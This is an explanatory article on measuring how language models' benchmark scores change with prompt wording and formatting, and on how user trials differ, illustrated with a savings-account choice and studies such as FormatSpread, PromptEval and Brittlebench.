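# Prompt Sensitivity Tests and User Trials for Evaluating Language Models

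## What the two methods measure

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, which consists of the user's message and any instructions a developer has added. Companies offer such models to the public for questions about health and money, so evaluators need to know how often the answers are right. They usually give the model a long list of questions with known answers and count the correct replies. That count can hide two kinds of failure. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, and it may do well when a tester supplies the question but badly when a member of the public does. Testers look for the first kind with prompt sensitivity tests, in which they reword or reformat a question and record what changes. Researchers look for the second with user trials, in which they measure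 how well people carry out a task with the model.

A choice between savings accounts shows both. The facts here come from the FCA's *Money talks* (2025), a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. A saver has emergency savings already, can put away £200 a month, does not intend to withdraw anything for a year, and wants the best interest rate without investing the money. Four accounts are on offer: easy access, fixed term, regular saver and cash ISA (a tax-free savings account). On the details that the FCA supplied, the regular saver account is the right choice. One could put the case to a model like this:

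- "I already have emergency savings. I can put away £200 a month, I won't touch it for a year, and I want it in cash at the best rate. Which of these four accounts should I pick?"
- "Which of these four accounts suits a saver with an emergency fund who pays in £200 monthly, makes no withdrawals for twelve months and wants the highest interest without investing?"
- "got my emergncy savings sorted, can do £200 a month, not touching it for a year. cash only, best rate pls. which of the 4 accounts??"

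All three versions contain the same facts. If a model recommends the regular saver account for the two tidy versions and the fixed-term account for the untidy one, the customer's spelling has changed its advice.

Now suppose that a customer with exactly these finances writes: "I want the best rate on my savings and I won't need the money for a year. Which account?" She has left out that she will be paying in £200 a month from her income. A fixed-term account, which usually takes a single lump sum, is a reasonable answer to her message and the wrong account for her. No rewording of the message would help, because the fact is missing from every version of it. (She is an invented customer. Participants in the FCA's experiment picked from ready-made questions and could not type their own.)

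### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or cases, called items, each with an agreed correct answer. The tester puts each item into a prompt, sends it to the model, marks the output (typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong) and averages the marks. The resulting percentage depends on the model, but also on which items the benchmark contains, how the tester worded the prompt and marked the answers, and chance in the model's output.

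Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. A different draw would have given a different score. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If a model has an even chance of being right on any question in the population, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two could easily come from the choice of questions. This holds even if both models always give the same answer to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set and generalized accuracy as performance across all questions like those in the set. A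 bank choosing a model for its customers would want to know its generalized accuracy.

The effect of wording can be small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports accuracy from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions for items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. That 1.4-point difference is still enough to swap two closely matched models on a leaderboard if their developers used different wordings.

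Chance affects a model's answer because the model builds it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the model uses the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more, and at 0 the model always takes the likeliest. A temperature of T turns each probability p into p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is still 1. If a model gives "regular" a probability of 60% and "fixed" 40% as the first word of its recommendation, it will recommend the fixed account, which is the wrong one, in about four runs out of ten at temperature 1, about three at 0.5, and none at 0.

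Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at 0. Doing so turns every near toss-up into a definite right or wrong answer, which can change the score. In one of Miller's worked examples, the setting alone raises a model's expected score on true-or-false questions from two thirds to three quarters. When a model has to write out its answer, Miller prefers asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee repeatable results. Messing cites measurements in which the systems that run the models still produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy. Some models, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models, accept only a temperature of 1, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026).

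Scores also depend on how answers are marked. For a multiple-choice item, a short program can compare the model's letter with the answer key, but the tester must still decide how to treat refusals. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from one benchmark, so counting refusals as wrong gives a very different score from leaving them out. Free-text answers are harder to mark, and testers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers and has its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small check on ten questions, with twenty runs for each of two equivalent sets of judging instructions. Changing the instructions reversed the majority verdict on several of the questions. On a safety benchmark called AILuminate, Messing found that differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8%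 of the variance in the average rating (variance measures how widely results scatter). *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to check a judge's scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

These sources are easy to confuse. If a tester runs each wording once and the answers differ, the cause may be the wording or the random sampling of tokens. In *Brittlebench*, a large study of rewording, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

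### When a reworded question is still the same question

A prompt sensitivity test means little if the rewording changes the question. Testers therefore use only meaning-preserving variations, which change the prompt but not the correct answer or the information needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues apply essentially this rule. A variant can be curt, clumsy or misspelt and still count, because the rule concerns the task and has little to do with style.

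Messing is stricter, and also requires the variants to share an answer format, a level of reasoning and a scoring method. The MMLU study shows why. A fifth wording accidentally left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Messing excluded that wording. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, and a careless reader would have concluded that the models were highly sensitive to phrasing.

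Changing a customer's name is about as safe as a variation gets, because a saver called Priya needs the same account as a saver called Tom. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) contains 341 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ only in the characters' names, and it excludes pairs in which the swap created an ambiguity.

Typos usually preserve a question's meaning too. "Emergncy savings" is still clear, but an extra zero on £200 changes the question, as does a slip that turns "won't need the money" into "will need the money". Romanou and colleagues barred typos from equations for this reason. They then had a language model check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of change (typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words), while three experts labelled a smaller sample. The model found five questions that had lost something essential, for instance because the alteration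 had broken up the phrase "greater than". That rate is reassuring, although it comes from those particular benchmarks and settings. Tran (2026) measures how well each of the 68 alterations in the software library *perturber* preserves meaning, which seems like good practice.

Reordering the list of accounts doesn't change which account is correct, as long as the tester updates the answer key to match. If the regular saver account moves from third place to first, the correct letter changes from C to A. An option such as "none of the above" no longer makes sense at the top of the list. When every option keeps its meaning after reordering, any change in the result is a fault in the model or the test. Messing cites work by Norah Alzahrani and colleagues in which minor reorderings shifted models by up to eight places in the MMLU rankings.

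Worked examples are harder to classify. Adding a few solved cases before the question, known as few-shot prompting, neither changes the correct answer nor removes information, so it fits the literal definition. But the examples show the model what a good answer looks like and sometimes how to reach one. Comparing prompts with and without examples therefore measures how much the examples help, and it is better to treat the two as separate conditions, as Romanou and colleagues do when reporting their results.

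Omitting a fact changes the task. If the saver's question leaves out the £200 a month, the regular saver account is no longer the only correct answer, and the best reply may be to ask how she plans to pay in. It would therefore be unfair to mark the model wrong for choosing another account. That account is still wrong for the customer, though, and researchers need trials with customers to study that problem.

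### How a user trial works

In a user trial, people carry out set tasks with a model and researchers measure the results, usually against a comparison group. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. In the FCA's experiment, the first arm read questions and answers about savings, the second had the same text plus a chatbot, and the third had only the chatbot. A language model had generated the chatbot's scripted replies beforehand. Everyone then chose one of the four accounts, and the main outcome was whether they chose the regular saver.

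Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a tool differ from people who don't. In both chatbot arms, participants who opened the chatbot did better than those who didn't. The FCA did not attribute the whole difference to the chatbot, because the people who opened it may have known more about savings or cared more about the task. That explanation is much weaker for differences between the randomly assigned arms, because random assignment spreads knowledgeable and motivated people roughly evenly across them.

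The set task is usually a vignette, a short written case such as a patient's symptoms or a saver's circumstances. With a vignette, researchers know the right answer and every participant faces the same problem. Vignettes lose some realism, because a participant playing a saver has the relevant facts on the page and no money at stake. Researchers also need to choose the comparison arm carefully. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical vignettes, people in the control arm could use any source they liked. This compared language models with whatever people would otherwise have consulted, which is a harder test for a model than a comparison with no help.

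That trial was also preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their objectives and approach before collecting any data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration for AI evaluations generally. It stops researchers from testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as such. The FCA did so elsewhere in the same research note, labelling an unplanned analysis of ratings of model-written financial definitions as exploratory.

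Most trials also ask participants what they thought of the tool, but positive answers don't show that it helped them. In the FCA's experiment, participants who had only the chatbot chose the right account less often than those who had only the written guidance. Yet participants in the chatbot arms were more likely to say that they would consider using a chatbot for financial decisions in future.

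### Why neither method can replace the other

A prompt sensitivity test measures whether a model's answer depends on wording when the prompt contains everything the model needs. A user trial measures whether people who have the tool get better results than similar people who do not. NIST separates the two kinds of evidence in its ARIA evaluation programme. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme has one level for testing the model and another for field testing with human users.

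Passing a prompt sensitivity test does not show that a model will work well for users, because a tester who knew the answer chose which facts to put in the prompt, and users have to make that choice themselves. A model could choose the regular saver account under every rewording and still fail the customer who never mentions her monthly payments. The medical trial found a gap of this sort. The models did far better on the ten vignettes alone than participants did with the same models' help, and neither standard benchmarks nor simulated users (language models playing patients) predicted the failures. The benchmark questions were not reworded, but rewording a complete question still leaves all the necessary facts in it.

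The result of a user trial is not a good guide to the effect of wording either. When a participant ends up with the wrong account, she may have left out a fact, phrased her message in a way that threw the model off, or misread or ignored the reply, and researchers can't tell which from the outcome alone. A good result doesn't show that wording is unimportant, since it averages over the messages those participants happened to write, and a model that fails on a rare phrasing can still do well on average. Researchers who keep the conversations can reword a participant's message or add the missing fact and run it through the model again, which amounts to a prompt sensitivity test with better source material than most testers have.

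## Formatting experiments that replaced one score with a range

In 2023 researchers usually tested a language model with one prompt format and reported one score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much that score depended on the format. The team took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the separators between labels and text, spacing, capitalisation and the style of the option labels. The models they tested, now long out of date, included Meta's LLaMA-2 family and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B scored 76 percentage points higher with one format than with another that meant the same.

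One of the tasks asks a model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt labelled its parts "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the two colons. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so with the colons the model must have favoured wrong labels quite consistently.

Most effects were much smaller. With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread (the gap between the best and worst score) was 7.5 points. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Changing the format could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two under a different format about 14% of the time. In roughly three quarters of those reversals,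 both leads were statistically significant.

### How FormatSpread works

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, which uses a grammar to generate equivalent formats and then searches for the best and worst of them.

In the grammar, a field consists of a descriptor such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a placeholder for the text. A format joins several fields with a line break or another string. For multiple-choice items, the grammar also sets the option labels (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around them. The grammar can change "Question: " to "QUESTION - ", but never "Question" to "Query", because a synonym might alter the meaning. Extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would write. If the option labels change from letters to numbers, the instructions change to match.

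The search is needed because of cost. Running 320 formats on 1,000 items takes 320,000 runs for each model and task. FormatSpread therefore treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a bandit problem, and uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. It starts wide and narrows as results come in.
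2. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
3. Run that format on a small batch of new items (20 in most of the experiments) and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Spend the other half in the same way on the lowest draws, keeping all the earlier results.
5. Subtract the worst format's estimated accuracy from the best one's.

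Suppose three formats got 15, 12 and 5 of their first 20 items right. If the draws are 0.68, 0.71 and 0.30, the format with 12 right gets the next batch because its draw is the highest. This gives it a fair chance to do better than it did on its first 20 items, while the format with 5 right rarely has the highest draw and so uses little of the budget.

With 320 formats and 51,200 runs, this search estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value, compared with 4 points when the runs were divided equally among the formats. For GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Measuring the spread cost under $10 per task on average.

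A simpler search that starts from a decent format and improves one detail at a time would not have worked. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as expected if the three scores were in random order.

### Rewording the instructions

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) varied the wording of the instructions rather than their formatting. GPT-3.5 wrote thousands of paraphrases and the researchers removed the faulty ones, which left roughly 200 wordings for a typical task. The study covered 39 tasks and 20 models and collected 6.5 million answers, each from one model to one item under one wording. It tested four of the models, all from OpenAI, only on a small scale.

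The rankings changed a lot with the wording. On one task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one wording and ninth under another. Small edits could also have opposite effects on similar models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter…" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

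Each wording ran on only 100 items, so some of this reshuffling is noise. Still, the differences between wordings were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. Some of these differences may come from strict marking, since two of the three benchmarks required an answer to match the key exactly (the section on scoring covers that dispute). Leaving the faulty paraphrases in hardly changed how the models ranked on their average or best scores, which is useful for testers on a budget.

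### The worst wording of each question

Both studies scored a format or an instruction on a whole set of items. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, looked at individual questions. They collected requests like those users send to chatbots, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A judge model then compared each of the tested model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50% means the two are about equal.

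Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across all eleven wordings of each request, 9.4% on the worst wording of each, and 54.9% on the best. The larger Llama-2 models scored higher on average than the smallest one, but their scores varied slightly more between wordings.

These figures measure how wording affects answers to individual items, which the spread in scores between templates (fixed text with a gap for each item) can miss. Suppose a model takes a two-item test and answers item 1 correctly only under template A and item 2 correctly only under template B. It scores 50% under both templates, so the spread is zero, yet it fails each item under one of them.

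Worst-case figures also partly reflect chance. If a model has a 50% chance of getting an item right whatever the wording, and a tester marks one answer for each of eleven wordings, the model will get only about one item in 2,000 right every time. The gap between 9.4% and 54.9% is therefore not all due to wording.

Cao and colleagues found no way to predict which wording would fail. The seven models they tested shared almost no worst prompts. When asked which of two wordings would get a better answer from it, Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly 53% of the time.

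### Estimating many scores from few runs

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running a hundred templates on all of them takes 1.4 million runs per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method in which a tester runs a small sample of the template-and-question pairs and estimates the rest. Its statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions, with templates in place of pupils.

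Each template has a parameter θ, which is higher for templates that work better, and each item has a difficulty β. In the basic version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

which is 50% when θ equals β and rises towards 100% as θ pulls ahead. The tester first runs a balanced sample, in which every template gets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of templates. A computer then finds the values of θ and β that make the observed results most likely. For every pair that the tester did not run, the formula supplies a probability, and a template's estimated score is the average of its real marks and these predicted ones.

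Suppose the fitting gives template A a θ of 1 and template B a θ of 0, and there are three items:

| | Easy item (β = −1) | Medium item (β = 0) | Hard item (β = 2) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A (θ = 1) | 0.88 (predicted) | 1 (observed) | 0.27 (predicted) | 0.72 |
| Template B (θ = 0) | 1 (observed) | 0.50 (predicted) | 0 (observed) | 0.50 |

Averaging only the real marks would have given A a perfect score based on one item. With a hundred templates, the tester sorts the estimated scores and reads off quantiles. The fifth lowest score is the 5% quantile, and the middle of the list is the median.

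Running the equivalent of two ordinary MMLU evaluations was enough to estimate the quantiles across 100 templates accurately. Estimating the median usually took far fewer runs than estimating the extremes. The same data make MMLU look steadier than the tasks in the earlier studies. For most of the 15 open models, the spread averaged around 10 points within a single subject but was much smaller across all 57 subjects together. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template.

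PromptEval's formula implies that a template with a higher θ than another is better on every example. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), found that a single template is rarely best or worst on all examples. Particular combinations of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. PromptEval can still estimate a template's overall score well, because these effects partly cancel out over many examples, but it is a poor guide for a user who wants to know which wording will fail on a given question.

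### Which figure to report

Suppose a bank tests ten savings questions under four wordings, and the model gets 9, 8, 8 and 5 right. The bank could report any of these:

| Figure | In this example | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 9 out of 10 | Choosing a template that the firm will fix |
| Mean | 7.5 out of 10 | Comparing models for general use |
| Spread | 4 questions | Deciding whether a score from one wording is enough |
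| Worst score | 5 out of 10 | Setting a floor when any of the wordings might be in use |
| 5% quantile | Needs many more wordings | Judging low-end performance for the public |
| Questions right under every wording | Between 0 and 5 | Checking that customers with the same question get the same answer |

The last figure is a range because the four scores do not show which questions the model got wrong. Its ten mistakes could have fallen on ten different questions, so that it missed every question under at least one wording, or all on the same five, so that it answered the other five correctly under every wording.

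A bank whose web form inserts each customer's monthly payment and goals into its own template can use the best wording and ignore the other three. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking that wording on new questions, since the best of several scores is partly luck. The bank should also repeat the test whenever it changes models. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared formats across 28 combinations of model and task, and the most successful format came first in only 12.

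A bank whose customers type their own messages cannot choose the wording of its prompts. The mean score is a good estimate of how often those customers will get a right answer only if the test wordings are about as common in the test as in real messages. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile for consumer products, as the performance that someone with no skill at writing prompts might get. But that quantile describes a poor template over a whole benchmark, while a customer sends one question in one wording. Measures of per-item consistency are closer to that situation. One is the brittleness score that Romanou and colleagues use, which the next section explains.

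The spread is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because it grows with the number of wordings tested. For Llama-2-70B-chat, Cao and colleagues found that the average gap between the best and worst wording was 16 points with two wordings, 34 with five and 45 with eleven. A single outlier can also make the spread large. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as the separator between worked examples. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a spread of almost 46 points, but it averaged 69.3% over all 30. The spread alone would make the model look far less stable than it is with most separators.

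A tester should therefore report the number of wordings with any spread or worst score. *ReliableEval* (2025) gives a method for estimating how many wordings a meaningful result requires.

### What reduces format sensitivity

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on eight small open models and 52 tasks, chosen much as Sclar and colleagues had chosen theirs. It measured each method's spread over ten formats, using an ordinary prompt with two worked examples as the baseline.

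Batch calibration did best, significantly reducing the spread on six of the eight models and raising average accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation. It corrects for a model's tendency to favor certain answers by comparing each answer's probability with its average over a batch of questions. Suppose a model gives option A 60% and option B 40% on one question, but over the batch A averages 70% and B 25%. A is below its average and B is well above, so the method picks B.

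Batch calibration's weakness is that it pushes the answers towards an even mix. On tasks altered so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than any other method's and ended up below that of the plain prompt. This would be a serious drawback in applications such as fraud screening, where nearly every case is innocent.

Template ensembles, which average the model's answer probabilities over several formats, reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, apparently because one bad format could drag down the average. A majority vote avoids this problem and doesn't need the probabilities, which companies often withhold. On ten of the tasks, voting cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Both models were already much steadier than the small ones (Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 16.1 on the same tasks),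 though their spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting requires one run for each format.

Training on varied formats raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread on only one of the eight models. Su and colleagues also got no benefit from training on varied separators, but telling Llama-3.1-8B which character separated the examples raised its average on a common-sense test from 29.9% to 57.8%. One possible reason for the poor results from training, according to Sadrieh, is that when a model learns from several phrasings at once, they often push the same parameter in opposite directions. Methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples, though only in models whose parameters were all trainable.

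Seleznyov and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice tasks. A bank's chatbot writes paragraphs, which can't simply be combined by majority vote. Cao and colleagues had tried a version for free text, in which the model writes one answer by averaging its next-token probabilities over all the paraphrases of a request. With Llama-2-70B-chat, this scored 31.4%, compared with 9.4% for the worst wordings, and was slightly above the model's usual average. With Llama-2-13B-chat, however, it lowered the score from an average of 24.0% to 17.3%, so a firm would need to test the method on its own model before using it.

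## Brittlebench: how much wording matters to recent models

Most of the models in the formatting experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models might be less sensitive to a stray colon or a typo. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to test this. The software alters the prompts of existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers, so that a tester can compare the scores before and after. The researchers ran it on eight models, all of which now have successors. Two are commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six are open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Meta's Llama 3 family.

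The alterations fall into four families. The examples here are invented and use the savings question:

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted small words, merged or split words, extra spaces | "Which of these four acounts suits a savre who…" |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt | """""Which of these four accounts…?""""" |
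| Augmentation | Added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal | "This matters a lot to me. Which of these four accounts…?" |
| Paraphrasing | New words, new sentence structure, or a free rewrite | "Of these four accounts, which is right for a saver who…?" |

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The other two are HumanEval, in which the model writes code, and GSM8K, in which it solves school mathematics problems.

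According to the check on meaning described earlier, 99.8% of the altered questions kept their meaning. GPT-5 was the judge, and it agreed with the human experts 94% of the time. The check did not cover the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote. Three AI experts rated a sample of the paraphrases on a five-point scale and gave a four or a five about 98% of the time.

So the altered questions nearly always have the same answers as the originals, but they may not resemble what people type. The default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of getting a typo, and another alteration puts five quotation marks at each end of a question, which few customers do. Paraphrases from a language model are probably tidier than what people write.

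### Which changes lower the score

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt, and the points it lost under the most harmful change in each family.

| Model | Original score (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
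| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. Competent paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it slightly helped two of the Llama models. These results are more reassuring for a bank whose customers write clear sentences than for one whose customers type hurriedly on their phones.

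GPT-5 lost about five points under every kind of paraphrase, but when Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for its worst paraphrasing loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The loss must therefore vary a lot between benchmarks. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scored below Qwen3-32B before any paraphrasing. Its results may not hold for people who use it with more reasoning.

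The largest loss in the table, 21.6 points, belongs to Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt. One should be careful with this figure. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding left the model at 10.7%, far below what it would have got by guessing. The marking program accepted only an option inside a special answer tag, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been answers in the wrong place. (The next section deals with failures of scoring.)

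Scores fell most on code. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number". A program with a space in a variable name does not run, so I hesitate to say the models misunderstood the question.

 

On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

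Several changes at once can lower a model's score much more than one change. Pairs of changes cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45 points, and the size of the drop depended on which change came first.

As in the earlier studies, rankings also changed. A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between two neighbours, so the rank correlation is more informative. It equals 1 when two rankings are identical, and one swap between neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos (about the same as three such swaps) and 0.63 for added line breaks.

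### How the brittleness score works

A drop in the average score can understate how many answers changed, because some go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. The brittleness score accounts for changes in both directions by splitting the variance of a model's marks into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompts.

Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model gets item i right, and let p̄ be the average of these rates over all items, which is the model's overall accuracy. A set of marks that are all 0 or 1, with an average of p̄, has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄). This total has two parts:

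item part = (average of pᵢ²) − p̄²

prompt part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The item part is the variance of the rates across items, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. The prompt part is the average variance within an item. Items the model gets right half the time add the most to it, and items the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing.

The prompt part multiplies out to p̄ − (average of pᵢ²). Adding the item part cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p̄ − p̄², so the two parts sum to the total. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by this total.

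Suppose a tester puts four questions to a model in five wordings each, on two different tests:

| | Correct rates | Accuracy | Item part | Prompt part | Total | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 65% | 0.1675 | 0.06 | 0.2275 | 26% |
| Test B | 1, 1, 1, 0.6 | 90% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 67% |

On both tests, the wording affects exactly one question, which the model gets right three times and wrong twice. The only difference is that test A also has a question the model never gets right. When a better model solves that question, the item part shrinks, the prompt part stays the same, and the score rises from 26% to 67%.

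The same thing happens as a benchmark saturates and models get nearly everything right. If a model answered 99 questions correctly under every wording and one more correctly under 60% of wordings, its brittleness score would be 60%, but hardly any customer would notice a problem. A tester should therefore report the prompt part as well as the ratio. Doubling the prompt part gives the probability that two wordings, drawn independently at random, get different marks on the same question. This probability is 12% on both of the small tests and about 0.5% on the 100-question test.

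Prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and for less than that, though still above 25%, for the two commercial models. For a model with 65% accuracy, a share of one half means that two random wordings get different marks on about 23% of questions. With 80% accuracy and a share of one quarter, the figure is 8%. A share of one half therefore does not mean that half of a model's score depends on wording.

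MMLU and GPQA had the highest prompt shares of the six benchmarks, both more than half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, which is plausible for MMLU. On GPQA, guessing could also raise the prompt share, at least for the smaller models, because a model that guesses among four options will be right under some wordings and wrong under others.

All the shares are upper limits, because with one run per prompt they also include the randomness in the model's answers. Wang found that this randomness usually contributed at least twice as much standard error as the choice of questions in comparisons between models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Brittlebench used nearly deterministic settings, which should have reduced the randomness, but measuring by how much would require repeated runs.

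The score also depends on the choice of alterations. A harsher set would raise it for every model, so readers can compare models tested on the same set but not scores from different studies. The score also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that recommends the fixed-term account under one wording and the cash ISA under the next counts as perfectly stable, because both are wrong.

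### Whether reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, helps it recover from small changes to the text of a question. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and three word-level changes: typos, deleted small words and extra spaces.

The alterations lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without the reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. (These accuracies are higher than those in the table above, probably in part because this analysis left out questions where a program could not extract an answer.) The alterations also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to a judge model, and worse reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers.

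A test of a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a mistyped letter into 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high.

The test of GPT-5.4 used only 100 questions per benchmark, so part of the gap between the two settings could be chance. The typos could also change the question itself by altering a number. On GSM8K, four smaller models went from right to wrong 77% of the time when swapped letters or digits affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Altered numbers cannot explain the whole gap, though, because reasoning did the most harm on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

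Zhu and colleagues found that running a spell-checker before Llama 3.1 8B saw the message recovered some of the performance lost to mistyped letters. When the typos were swapped letters, it made performance worse because the checker sometimes chose the wrong word. Asking the model to repair the text first was riskier. On one reading test, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote the passage that the questions were about.

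### Synonyms and sentence structure

Brittlebench suggests that good paraphrases are fairly harmless. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, got a less reassuring result with 23 models. They used a language model to write two versions of each question, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the grammatical structure, for example from active to passive.

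On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The losses were closer on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, at 3.4 and 2.7 points on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-text answers, the losses were 1.3 and 0.5 points out of 50.

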